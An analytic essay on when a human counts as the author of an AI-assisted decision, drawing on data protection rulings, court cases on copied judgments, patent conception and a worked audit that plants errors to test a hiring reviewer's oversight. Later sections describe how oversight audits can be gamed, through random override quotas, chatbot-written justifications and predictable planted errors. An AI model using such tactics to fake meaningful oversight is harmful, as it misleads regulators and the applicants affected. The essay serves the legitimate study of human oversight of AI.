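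The ruling may matter for hiring software. If a company nearly always rejects the applicants a vendor's system ranks low, a court could extend the reasoning and treat the ranking itself as the decision. This would not make the vendor the author of the eventual appointment, because a score can rule applicants out without determining who is hired. Even in the SCHUFA case, a good score did not guarantee a loan.

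Companies can face large penalties for leaving humans out of decisions. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because its systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, complaints from 171 French drivers led to the case, which concerned events from 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine.

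An earlier Dutch case is more useful for deciding what counts as a human decision, because Uber said its staff had been involved. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. For example, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. Uber lost on this point because it could not prove what its reviewers had contributed, which is a very different starting point from the one courts use for judges.

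Article 22 itself hasn't changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal concerned when solely automated decisions are lawful, and kept the word "solely". The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the main data protection changes, and none concerned automated decisions. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

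### Judges who copy one side's text

A manager who pastes the AI system's reason for choosing Hanna into the appointment file is doing what judges have long done with lawyers' arguments. The Supreme Court of Canada considered the practice in *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013). A baby had suffered brain damage at birth, and the trial judge awarded the family about C$4 million. He had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's written submissions, without saying so. The other 47 were mainly in his own words.

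An appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It presumed that judges act with integrity and impartiality, and required the party challenging the judgment to rebut that presumption with strong evidence. The evidence must lead a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances to conclude that the judge had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently. The Supreme Court discouraged extensive copying but did not consider it enough to rebut the presumption, because reasons can reflect the judge's thinking even when the prose is not original.

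The judge in this case had rejected some of the family's arguments, which was evidence that he had considered the others. A few departures from the supplied text can thus outweigh a long stretch of agreement. But the presumption that he had made the decision himself did not shield his findings from review. The Supreme Court set most of them aside and upheld liability only against one doctor who had failed to obtain the mother's informed consent.

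In the leading American case, *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a committee choosing a recreation director had passed over Phyllis Anderson, the only woman among eight applicants, for a younger man. The trial judge found sex discrimination and told the parties so in a short memorandum. He then asked Anderson's lawyer to draft detailed findings and let the city respond to the draft before issuing his own version.

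The US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt one side's findings word for word, but held that such findings are still the judge's. An appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous, as with any other findings of fact. It must accept a plausible account of the evidence even if it would have weighed the evidence differently. In Anderson's case, the judge had also given the lawyer a framework, heard objections and changed the draft considerably, so the Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were his own considered conclusions.

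The judge announced the result before the lawyer wrote the reasons. A manager who chooses Hanna and then asks an AI system to write up the case for her is in a similar position. But the original hiring manager read the reasons first and may have had no view until then. This doesn't prove that the manager merely copied the system's judgment, but it reverses the order that reassured the Supreme Court.

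In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a US federal appeals court rejected an opinion that a trial judge had adopted almost entirely from one party's draft. It found nothing in the record to show that the judge had reviewed the matter independently. The court distinguished opinions, which explain a judge's legal reasoning, from the findings of fact in *Anderson*.

Giving a hiring manager the same benefit of the doubt as a judge would be risky. Judges hear from opposing parties, so even a judge who copies the winner's argument has also received the loser's. Their reasons are public, and the loser can appeal. The manager usually sees one ranking from one system, and a rejected applicant may never find out that the ranking existed. The presumption in *Cojocaru* also rests on the judge's oath and office, which are not evidence that people in other jobs think before they approve a decision.

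### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Judges who copy still intend to give judgment, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered an official letter that did not reflect any official's intention. Pintarich owed tax and interest and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official entered some details into a computer template, which generated a letter saying that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle the debt, including the interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later told him that he still owed interest.

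Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a binding decision to cancel the rest. Two of the three judges disagreed. They said that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had not reached any conclusion about cancelling the interest. The majority did not presume from the letter's appearance that someone had decided what it said.

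The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law should adapt to automation. Organisations increasingly make complex decisions without a human mental process, and Kerr was concerned that officials could go back on what they had told people by pointing to what they had privately thought. The letter would have looked the same if the official had read it and meant it.

Under European data protection law, a person gains rights when no human made the decision, whereas Pintarich lost the benefit of the letter for that same reason. Anyone choosing a test of human authorship should therefore consider who will want to show that no human made the decision.

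The majority's test in *Pintarich* excludes accidents but not rubber-stamping, so it is also easier to pass than it may sound. A manager who clicks "appoint" beside Hanna's name without reading anything has still concluded that Hanna should get the job, whereas the official in *Pintarich* had reached no conclusion about the interest.

Legislators can avoid the question of whether a human made a decision by legally treating someone as having made it. Under Australia's Migration Act, a minister may arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions, which the law then treats as the minister's own. This establishes who is accountable for a decision, but not whose judgment determined it.

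### Inventors and the rule of conception

Patent law comes closest to requiring that a person produce the option rather than just approve it. In the United States, an inventor must have *conceived* the invention, which means forming in their mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea is definite enough if someone with ordinary skill in the field could put it into practice without extensive research or experiments.

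In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), an appeals court held that people can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the drug AZT, and government scientists then tested it on the virus in human cells. The court found that, for most of the patents, the company's scientists had conceived the invention before the results came in. The government scientists' tests were essential to showing its value, but running them did not make those scientists inventors.

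AI systems can reverse these roles, with the system proposing a molecule and a person testing it. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor, but it is less clear whether the person who tested the molecule qualifies. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told applicants to use a test for joint inventors, which requires each person to have contributed significantly. It warned that merely recognising the value of an AI system's output would not necessarily be enough.

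The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and reserves the joint-inventor test for cases with more than one human. If one person used an AI system, the office asks only whether that person conceived the invention. It still presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors, so examiners will not normally investigate how much of the idea came from a machine.

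This makes the test simpler to state, but doesn't resolve the difficult case. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a drug with certain properties, reads the structure it proposes and understands it completely. The chemist now has a definite idea of the whole invention, but it is debatable whether the chemist *formed* that idea or received it. If a colleague had supplied the structure, the colleague would be the inventor. Calling the system a tool rules it out as the inventor, but doesn't show that the chemist invented the drug.

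### Matching the legal elements to the four tests

Most of these rules combine parts of several tests. The table shows the nearest match for each.

| Rule | Dependence on the person | Veto | Understanding of the rationale | Unaided alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft criteria | Review has an actual impact | Authority to alter the decision | Understands the system and considers the relevant data | Not required |
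| California | Not required | Authority to make or change the decision | Can interpret the output and analyses it with other information | Not required |
| EU, under the 2017 guidelines | Actual influence on the result | Authority and competence to change it | Considers all the relevant data | Not required |
| *Cojocaru* and *Anderson* | Not required | Comes with the judge's office | Judge considered the issues and reached their own conclusions | Not required |
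| *Pintarich* | Outward act expresses an official's conclusion | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| US patent conception | Inventor formed the idea | Not required | Has a definite idea of the complete invention | Partly: must form the chosen idea, but may use aids |

SCHUFA has no row because it tests how strongly a decision depends on the AI system. A finding that a bank drew strongly on a score makes it harder to believe that bank staff made the decision, but it doesn't measure what they contributed.

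The data protection rules differ most on whether a person must actually influence outcomes or only have the power to. California requires a real review and the power to change the outcome, but it doesn't require the reviewer to change any result. The 2017 EU guidelines require actual influence. The UK draft criteria mention both, and their example of the late employee suggests that a review can have an "actual impact" even when it confirms what the system flagged. A manager who approves 300 recommendations in a row could therefore easily satisfy the Californian definition but have to justify those approvals in Europe.

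The match for understanding is looser than it appears in the table. The UK and Californian rules require the reviewer to understand the system or its output, not the reasons for preferring Hanna to the other candidates. A manager could have all the training mentioned in the UK criteria and still not know what makes a good head of customer support. The duties to consider the relevant data and analyse other information partly make up for this, since it is hard to do either properly without forming some view of the candidates.

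None of the data protection or court tests requires the person to be able to come up with options unaided. Such a requirement would disqualify many competent reviewers, just as it would disqualify patients who can't devise their own treatment, and a regulator would have trouble checking it. But a manager who has used the AI system for so long that they could no longer draw up a shortlist can still meet every UK and Californian requirement if they can assess the candidates in front of them.

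Even patent law's conception rule is only a partial substitute. It concerns what the inventor did, not an ability the inventor still has. It requires just the idea in the patent, so someone who could think of only one solution can be its inventor. Inventors may also use other people's services and ideas in perfecting an invention without losing their claim to it.

In hiring, data protection law addresses some of the same problems as the test of unaided alternatives. UK law treats each of the 195 rejections as a separate decision, so the company is answerable for how the AI system narrowed the pool of candidates, even if the manager chose well among the remaining five. This works only because the rejected options are people with rights. If the manager asks an AI system how to stop staff leaving and receives five proposals, no proposal it left out has rights that would give someone grounds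 to complain.

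## Where the tests give opposite answers

Legal rules that combine several tests are easy to apply to a reviewer who passes all of them or none. But a manager can pass any one of the four authorship tests while failing any other, at least when the removal test is used to judge dependence on the person.

### Five versions of the hiring case

Suppose the company appoints the AI system's first choice on Friday unless the manager intervenes, and the system has ranked Hanna first. The table shows the results for five managers. One of them writes a marking scheme and works under a different arrangement, in which nobody can cancel the offer.

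| What the manager does | Removal test | Veto | Understanding | Unaided alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks Hanna from the applications, then finds that the AI system ranked her first | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tosses a coin and rejects Hanna, with no idea how to recognise a good candidate | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Compares the five candidates and accepts Hanna, but could not have found anyone suitable alone | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
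| Writes a marking scheme and lets the AI system send the top scorer a final offer | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Could name good rivals, but accepts Hanna because of a score nobody can explain | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The managers who accept Hanna fail the removal test because she would have got the job on Friday anyway. The manager who tossed a coin passes it because Hanna lost the job as a result of the toss. The manager who wrote the marking scheme also passes if the company would otherwise have used another standard and hired someone else. For any two tests, one row shows a pass on the first and a fail on the second, and another row shows the reverse, so no test implies another.

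The most debatable entry is the pass for understanding in the marking-scheme row, because that manager has read nothing about the winner. The pass is fair if the scheme is simple enough for the manager to say what would place one applicant above another, whichever two are compared. Anyone who disagrees can instead use the earlier example of software that replaces the manager's choice whenever it differs from the AI system's. A manager who picks Hanna on her merits under that software understands the choice but has no veto.

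The variation test is less independent of the others. Using a working veto would have changed the outcome, so anyone who has one passes the variation test for that input. Someone can also pass without a veto, since a different marking scheme could have produced a different winner even though nobody could cancel the offer. If the test varies the manager's opinion instead of the final click, a manager with a working veto can fail it. The manager who follows the score would have accepted Hanna whatever they thought of her.

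### When the AI system is the better judge

The conflict between accuracy and the human share is the sharpest because it grows as AI systems improve. Suppose half of all applicants deserve an interview, and an AI system makes mistakes equally often about both halves. A manager corrects every mistake and never overrules the system when it is right. The human share is 0.47 if the system is right 90% of the time, but only 0.08 if it is right 99% of the time. The manager's judgment is perfect in both cases, but the share falls because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

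Real managers also make mistakes, and the more often they follow the system, the less they can raise or lower joint accuracy. As *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out, joint accuracy approaches the AI system's own as reliance approaches 100%. If the system is right 90% of the time and a manager follows 95% of its yes-or-no recommendations, the manager will be right between 85% and 95% of the time.

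People who overrule a good adviser often do worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. This suggests that many of them were biased or mistaken, though some may have known things that the test missed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cautions that such studies don't show that less human discretion is always better.

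A higher human share can even be a sign of a less useful system. Douer and Meyer tested their prediction about badly matched aids on 30 students. The students' measured share was 43% with an aid that matched their priorities and 85% with an equally sensitive aid that did not. A company could therefore raise its managers' share by buying software that doesn't match their priorities. Douer and Meyer expect that regulators and designers will have to choose, case by case, between better performance and more human involvement.

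Better AI doesn't always produce better joint decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 résumés for a job that needed mathematics. The résumés came from an international skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each candidate was. Some recruiters worked alone, and others were randomly given better or worse AI and knew its quality. Those with better AI put in less effort and made less accurate choices than those with worse AI. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

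Dell'Acqua's model explains how this can happen. A recruiter can either rely on the AI system or check a candidate at a cost. In the model, checking always reveals the truth. Suppose it costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. If the system leaves the recruiter 80% sure, checking is worth the cost, and the decision will be right. If a better system leaves the recruiter 95% sure, checking isn't worth the cost, and one such decision in twenty will be wrong. These errors disappear as the system approaches perfection, so accuracy falls at first and then recovers. While accuracy is falling, the company gets less human judgment and worse decisions.

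Paying people to stay alert may not solve this. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that vigilance can become harder to reward as AI gets more reliable. It also matters whether the person has information the system lacks. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI system with little information in common can do better together than either alone, until the system is good enough to work by itself. If they have nearly the same information, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the system alone as the system improves.

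### Whether good deference is authorship

Suppose a manager learns that the AI system is the better judge and accepts its first choice every time. The strongest reason to call this less authorship is that the system's judgment now settles who gets each job. If the vendor changed the software to favour people with hotel experience, the company would start hiring them, whether or not the manager valued that experience. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a system can change what people notice and how confident they feel while leaving them responsible for the final decision.

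The best opposing case is the track-record argument, which Lange (2025) applies to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If an authority is reliably more accurate than someone, that person will be right most often by replacing their own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two would lower their accuracy. On this view, the manager has made a good decision to rely on advice, and requiring a larger contribution from the manager would lead to worse appointments. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast has still decided to take it, despite contributing nothing to the forecast.

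Lange treats the system's output as a strong reason to add to one's own reasons, not as a complete replacement for them. The system may have missed something the person knows, and its good record can lead people to assume that it considered everything. People should defer unless the question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have a reason the system probably didn't consider. A manager who watches for all four exceptions might go months without overruling anything, and so have a human share of 0 while still exercising judgment.

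The umbrella example is weaker than it looks because a forecast supplies a fact and leaves the person to decide whether getting wet matters, while a ranking already depends on how the candidates' strengths were weighed against one another. So even a manager who defers well has authored only the policy of deferring and any exceptions to it. That may show that the manager acted sensibly, but not that the manager chose Hanna.

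Organisations can also have reasons to limit their use of AI that have nothing to do with authorship. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes an invented clinic that screens for cancer. Using AI raises the average value of its diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on the paper's scale. But in 1% of cases, the AI leads a doctor to miss a cancer that the doctor would have found alone. Reviewers discover 80% of these misses, and each discovery is very damaging to the clinic. Once Lehner and Yeo include such damage, AI is worth only 0.15 to the clinic, so the clinic would do better to avoid AI, even though its patients would get worse diagnoses on average.

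### Speed, volume and useful advice

AI systems can work faster than people can follow, even when people make most of the final decisions. *Atria Dawn* (2026) gives figures from a project in which researchers used AI agents to develop a new AI system. The researchers made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of those about methods and parameters. But over four weeks, the daily median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5, which gave the researchers more to understand. At 30 seconds per action, the time needed to check the work behind one prompt would have risen from under six minutes to over fourteen.

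People have supervised machines from a distance for decades, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that research on this mostly covered trained operators of equipment with fixed functions. Today's agents take open-ended requests from ordinary users. One way for users to keep up with an agent is to study its plan and leave the details to it. The person can then author the plan, though it is hard to know which details will matter.

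The test of unaided alternatives conflicts with the value of advice, because the most useful advice is often something the person could not have come up with alone. Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied AI systems that interview applicants and report to recruiters. In one experiment, recruiters drew up shortlists from the same pool with or without the reports, and in the other, the AI interview was part of a real hiring process. Candidates shortlisted using AI interviews passed a final human interview more often, by 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in the other. The larger difference could be due to chance, because its standard error was 11.8 points. Also, three-quarters of the applicants invited to an AI interview never completed it.

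These recruiters still chose their own shortlists, which suggests that the conflict is milder when AI supplies information than when it supplies options. But Zeiser argues in *Owning Decisions* (2024) that even purely descriptive systems depend on value judgments. In an AI interview, for example, someone has to decide what counts as a good answer.

### Ways to combine the tests

If authorship required passing all four tests, none of the five managers in the table would be an author, including the one who had already picked Hanna independently. Using the variation test instead of the removal test would count that manager as an author, but would still exclude the one who wrote the marking scheme and most patients who choose between treatments. If passing any one test were enough, too many people would count as authors. All five managers would qualify, even the one who tossed a coin, and a managing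 director with the power to cancel appointments would author every appointment in the company.

A profile avoids both faults by reporting the four results separately, as each row of the table does. It can also allow for degrees. Zeiser suggests that owning a decision may be gradual, depending on how well people understand a tool and how closely its values match theirs. But a tribunal deciding whether a rejection was solely automated must answer yes or no, and two judges could agree on every entry in a profile and still disagree about the verdict.

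A verdict is easier to reach if the test is chosen to suit the purpose. For example, the veto matters for blame, while unaided alternatives matter for whether the manager still has independent judgment. Some purposes may not require authorship. Zeiser notes that where people mainly want someone to be liable, a person could agree in advance to take the blame.

People may choose the purpose that gives the answer they want. A company that wants to show a human was in charge would cite the manager's veto, while a manager trying to escape blame would say Hanna would have got the job anyway. The purpose should therefore be settled before anyone knows which answer it will lead to.

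The remaining option is to name an author for each step. This suits Jobindex, where, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, recruiters analyse the job advertisement, assess the recommended candidates and add others through manual searches. A record of who found each candidate would answer many questions about authorship there. Naming an author for each step works less well when both parties contribute to the same step, such as when a manager compares candidates while reading the AI system's comments. The steps also aren't independent, since the shortlist limits whom the manager can choose.

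Choosing a test by its purpose and assigning an author to each step of the decision work best together. An applicant who missed the shortlist has reason to ask who authored the shortlist, and how carefully the manager compared the final five doesn't affect the answer.

### Who set the standard

A manager could pass all four tests while using a standard that nobody had thought about. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a firm that trains a hiring system on its old records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter can override the ranking at any time, and the firm knows who signed off on each decision. But nobody at the firm has considered what "high performer" should mean. Walton concludes that the recruiter has full control and the decision has no author.

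Walton, an independent researcher, founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses and is a named inventor on a patent application for a system that applies some of these ideas. These interests are a reason for some caution about the paper's design advice, though its main argument doesn't depend on data from the business.

Walton defines authorship as judgment for which someone is answerable, exercised at five points:

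- the ends the system serves
- the standards for a good output
- how people verify the output
- the moment when someone accepts it and acts on it
- the final form, for which someone must answer.

Walton considers all five points necessary. People can settle the ends and standards in advance, but the other three points arise with every decision. The standard need not be correct, since people can author a bad standard or use a good one that nobody authored.

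Zeiser addresses a similar problem by asking whether the recruiter understands and endorses the values built into the tool. Walton objects that people may be willing to defend a standard they never chose. They can adopt one from somebody else, but they have to consider it. A doctor who joins the profession adopts its standards for medical records, whereas a firm that buys hiring software may simply receive a definition of merit with it.

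This identifies a gap in the four tests, but the proposal is unclear about the manager who wrote the marking scheme. Walton requires someone to verify and accept each output, which that manager doesn't do, but also says that a person who sets the ends and standards can be answerable while "nowhere near the moment of action."

The difference between adopting a standard and being willing to defend it would also be hard to prove. A firm could adopt the vendor's definition in a ten-minute meeting, and its minutes would look much like those of a firm that had considered the definition seriously.

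The proposal is also demanding. Walton accepts that many organisations used inherited standards long before AI, but argues that AI makes the failure easier to commit and harder to see. Yet a recruiter who carefully compares five candidates using an inherited standard has still decided which of them gets the job. It seems better to say that the standard has no author, or a different one, than that nobody authored the choice.

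### Shared authorship and decisions with no author

If an AI system cuts 200 applicants to five and a manager chooses carefully among them, it is natural to say they share authorship, because each decided part of the outcome. Walton compares distributed authorship to a film, which can have a structure of authorship even with hundreds of contributors.

One objection to shared authorship is that it lets each party blame the other. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that this is hard to avoid when parties act in turn and can see each other's moves. In their example, the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure. With two parties, ruling out every such outcome requires making one of them a dictator, able from the start to guarantee whichever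 result it wants. Even that may not be enough, since Congress already has that power in the example. But these results concern the power to prevent an outcome, so they support shared responsibility more directly than shared authorship.

Another objection is that an AI system can't be an author because it can't answer for what it does. That is a good reason not to shift part of the blame onto the system, but it gives little support for crediting the manager with judgments the manager never made.

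If an AI system's ranking doesn't count as judgment, some decisions may have no author. The clearest candidate is an appointment where the system ranks applicants by copying patterns in old records and a manager approves the result without reading anything. One objection is that an engineer at the vendor must have chosen what the system predicts. Walton replies that even a vendor who thought hard about the term "high performer" was choosing for a product in general, not for this firm's vacancy. This is a strict requirement, since most standards are useful because they cover many cases.

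Under a formal definition, nobody may be responsible even when several people used their judgment. Naumov and Tao, in their work on responsibility gaps, imagine a Senate of two members who vote by secret ballot, with the vice president breaking ties. If both vote yes, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed a rejection alone. The same would be true if a manager and an AI system independently approved Hanna's appointment and a director settled disagreements. Naumov and Tao prove that a process in which everyone can see the earlier moves always leaves someone responsible if and only if every possible path includes a point at which one party can decide the outcome either way. But Hanna's appointment would not lack an author just because the manager and the system agreed.

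The practical objection to a verdict of "no author" is that nobody may be held responsible. Walton instead expects blame to fall on the front-line recruiter, who is the easiest person to replace. The verdict could protect that recruiter and show the firm that someone should have set the standard. But it could also help the firm escape its obligations, as it helped the tax office in *Pintarich*, unless the law holds firms to decisions that nobody authored.

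## How the tests could be applied in practice

A company that wants a profile of all four tests will find some much harder to measure than others. The ranking below orders the tests by how well a company can measure them, not by how much they reveal about authorship.

### Which tests are easiest to measure

| Rank and test | Data needed | One decision or a run? | Main cost | How people can game it |
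|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Veto | The company's rules, then rejection rates for seeded errors and ordinary recommendations | Rules cover one decision, rates need a run | Preparing errors and undoing them | Reject more of everything, or learn what planted errors look like |
| 2. Dependence on the person | Logs of recommendations and choices, ideally with some recommendations hidden or changed at random | A run | Little for logs, more for an experiment | Override at random |
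| 3. Unaided alternatives | Options written before seeing the AI system's | Sometimes one decision | Reading time | Ask another AI system for names |
| 4. Understanding of the rationale | Answers to questions about altered cases | Mostly a run | Writing and checking the cases | Copy reasons, or run the altered case through the system |

The veto test is the easiest to apply because auditors can plant recommendations they know are wrong and check whether the reviewer rejects them. To test dependence, a company with good logs can calculate the human share in minutes, but it needs an experiment to tell whether the reviewer copied the AI or just happened to agree with it. A saved list of names is strong evidence if it includes the person appointed, and weak evidence otherwise. Understanding is the hardest to test because nobody can watch a person weigh reasons, and an explanation is easy to copy.

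The cheapest alternative is a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how auditors might check the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Companies can complete one quickly, but it may not show that the oversight works. Experiments can show that, but they require expertise in research methods. Their results also may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive.

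### An audit of one hiring desk

Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen applicants for many posts. For each applicant, the system recommends an interview or a rejection and gives a written reason. A reviewer then accepts or overrules the recommendation. The company decides to audit 400 of one reviewer's decisions.

1. The auditors write down what result would count as a failure. Langer and colleagues warn that companies can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight.
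2. Two experienced recruiters pick 40 applications where the right answer is clear, and the auditors replace the system's recommendation with the wrong one. They mark 20 unqualified applicants for interview and 20 strong applicants for rejection.
3. The reviewer works through all 400 at the usual pace.
4. The auditors correct the 40 decisions before the company contacts anyone.

The wrongful rejections matter because reviewers may treat recommendations to reject differently from recommendations to accept. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on UK employers, describes a manager who looks carefully at applicants the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. An audit that planted only unqualified applicants would miss this difference.

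Researchers who plant errors to test AI reviewers have faced similar design problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes a clean copy of each scientific paper to measure false alarms. It spreads twelve errors over three other copies, because a paper full of errors would be unrealistic. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. The hiring audit should therefore include some recommendations that omit a disqualifying fact, as well as some that misstate one.

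The reviewer also needs a fair chance of finding each error. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the evidence that exposed the error was always visible, so missing information could not explain a failure. The time available for checking matters too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught a third of planted errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine. If the company gave its reviewer a quiet week for the audit, the result would be weak evidence of how many errors the reviewer catches in a busy week.

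Each planted recommendation needs a plausible reason, since reasons can make bad advice more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people answer moral dilemmas after hearing what they believed were an AI system's answers, which went against common moral norms. Participants conformed more when the answers included a sentence or two of justification.

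The test of unaided alternatives uses ten other posts with about 40 applicants each. For each post, the reviewer saves a list of five names before seeing the AI system's five. The test of understanding uses 30 old applications, each with one fact changed. For each application, the reviewer predicts the system's recommendation and also says what they would decide themselves.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
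|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors overruled | 26 of 40 (65%) | 50–78% |
| – unqualified applicants marked for interview | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70–97% |
| – strong applicants marked for rejection | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22–61% |
| Ordinary recommendations overruled | 18 of 360 (5%) | 3–8% |
| Appointees already on the reviewer's own list | 6 of 10 (60%) | 31–83% |
| Correct predictions of the system's recommendation | 21 of 30 (70%) | 52–83% |

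The reviewer's veto is clearly discriminating, since the two rejection rates differ by 60 percentage points. But the reviewer was much better at stopping unqualified applicants than at rescuing strong ones, which the overall figure of 65% does not show.

The audit also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewer misses. If all 18 of the ordinary recommendations the reviewer overruled were real errors, and the reviewer catches real errors as often as planted ones, then the 360 ordinary recommendations contained about 28 real errors (18 ÷ 0.65), and the reviewer missed about ten. The number missed would be lower if some of the 18 were good recommendations, and could be much higher if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

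The company should leave out the planted errors when it calculates the human share. If the system recommends interviews for half of the applicants and the reviewer overrules both kinds of recommendation equally often, the share is 0.29 for the 360 ordinary decisions. It would be about 0.50 for all 400 decisions, only because the auditors gave the reviewer extra mistakes to correct.

The other two results are less decisive. Two of the six appointees on the reviewer's own list were not on the AI system's list, so the reviewer can find good candidates alone, but ten posts are too few to estimate how often. The reviewer got 21 of the 30 predictions right. Someone guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time, so the reviewer knows something about how the system works. In eight cases, the reviewer's own decision would have differed from the recommendation they expected from the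 system, which suggests that they have views of their own.

Profiling one reviewer with these tests would take more than 50 hours. If two recruiters each spend 20 minutes on every planted error, 40 errors take nearly 27 hours. Reading 400 applications for the ten extra posts takes another 20 hours at three minutes each, and the prediction questions might take five.

### What the profile cannot say about one appointment

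Suppose Hanna was among the applicants whose ordinary recommendation the reviewer accepted, and she eventually got a job. Two very different reviewers could have produced the same results on the planted errors:

- One reads nine in ten of the applications marked for interview and two in five of those marked for rejection, spots every planted error in them, and clicks through the rest.
- The other reads every application carefully but is bad at recognising a wrongful rejection.

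If the reviewer skips applications, there is a one in ten chance that nobody read Hanna's. For an applicant the system recommended rejecting, that chance is three in five. If the reviewer reads everything, both chances are zero. The audit can't distinguish between these two reviewers, so it can't show whether the reviewer made a judgment about Hanna.

Evidence about Hanna's own case would help more. If the software shows that the reviewer never opened her application, the reviewer can hardly have assessed it. If the reviewer had it open for five minutes, they may have read it or been doing something else. The best evidence would be a list with Hanna's name on it, saved before the recommendation arrived, but the company collects such lists for only ten posts. The profile is useful mainly as background that makes a claim of careful review more or less believable.

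### Gaming the tests

A company that wants to show meaningful human involvement might tell its reviewers to overrule 10% of recommendations. Suppose the reviewer in the audit currently overrules 5% of ordinary recommendations and meets the quota by overruling another 18 at random. Most of those 18 applicants would probably get the wrong result, and random overrides would catch only about one of the 14 planted errors that the reviewer had missed. The quota would still raise the human share from 0.29 to 0.47, but it would slightly reduce the difference between the two rejection rates, from 60 points to about 57.

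Required justifications are also easy to fake with a chatbot. If the company asks for reasons only when the reviewer overrules the system, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, which may lead to fewer overrides. The company would do better to ask reviewers about a random sample of both acceptances and overrides, in conversation and without notice, though reviewers can still invent their reasons.

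Reviewers can learn to recognise planted errors if the auditors always use the same kind, such as a missing driving licence. The company could also cheat by planting very obvious errors, auditing only its best reviewers or warning reviewers the day before. An outside auditor who chooses the errors and the dates would prevent most of this, but would cost more.

### Whether it is ethical to plant errors in live decisions

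The applicants bear the greatest risk. In the audit, the reviewer rejects 12 strong applicants who would have had an interview if the auditors had not altered the recommendations. The auditors have to find and correct all 12 decisions, and one clerical slip could lose someone a job. Even these corrections may not undo all the harm, because a reviewer who has just accepted that a strong applicant was unsuitable might judge the next few by a distorted standard.

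Invented applicants avoid the risk of wrongly rejecting a real person, but they could still affect how the reviewer judges others. Replaying old cases avoids both problems, but the reviewer may recognise the cases or realise that nothing depends on the answers. Where the company can't delay a decision until someone has corrected it, as in emergency medicine, replays or simulations seem the only defensible choice.

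The reviewer is also a subject of the test. Venerina and colleagues deceived their participants, but an ethics committee had approved the study, the participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers told them the truth afterwards. Employees are less free to refuse. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that audits with planted errors happen, without saying when, and to show them their results afterwards. They also need to know which errors were planted, because 40 extra mistakes make the system look worse than it is and may lead them to distrust good advice. The company should be wary of using the results to discipline anyone, since even 40 planted errors leave an interval 28 percentage points wide.

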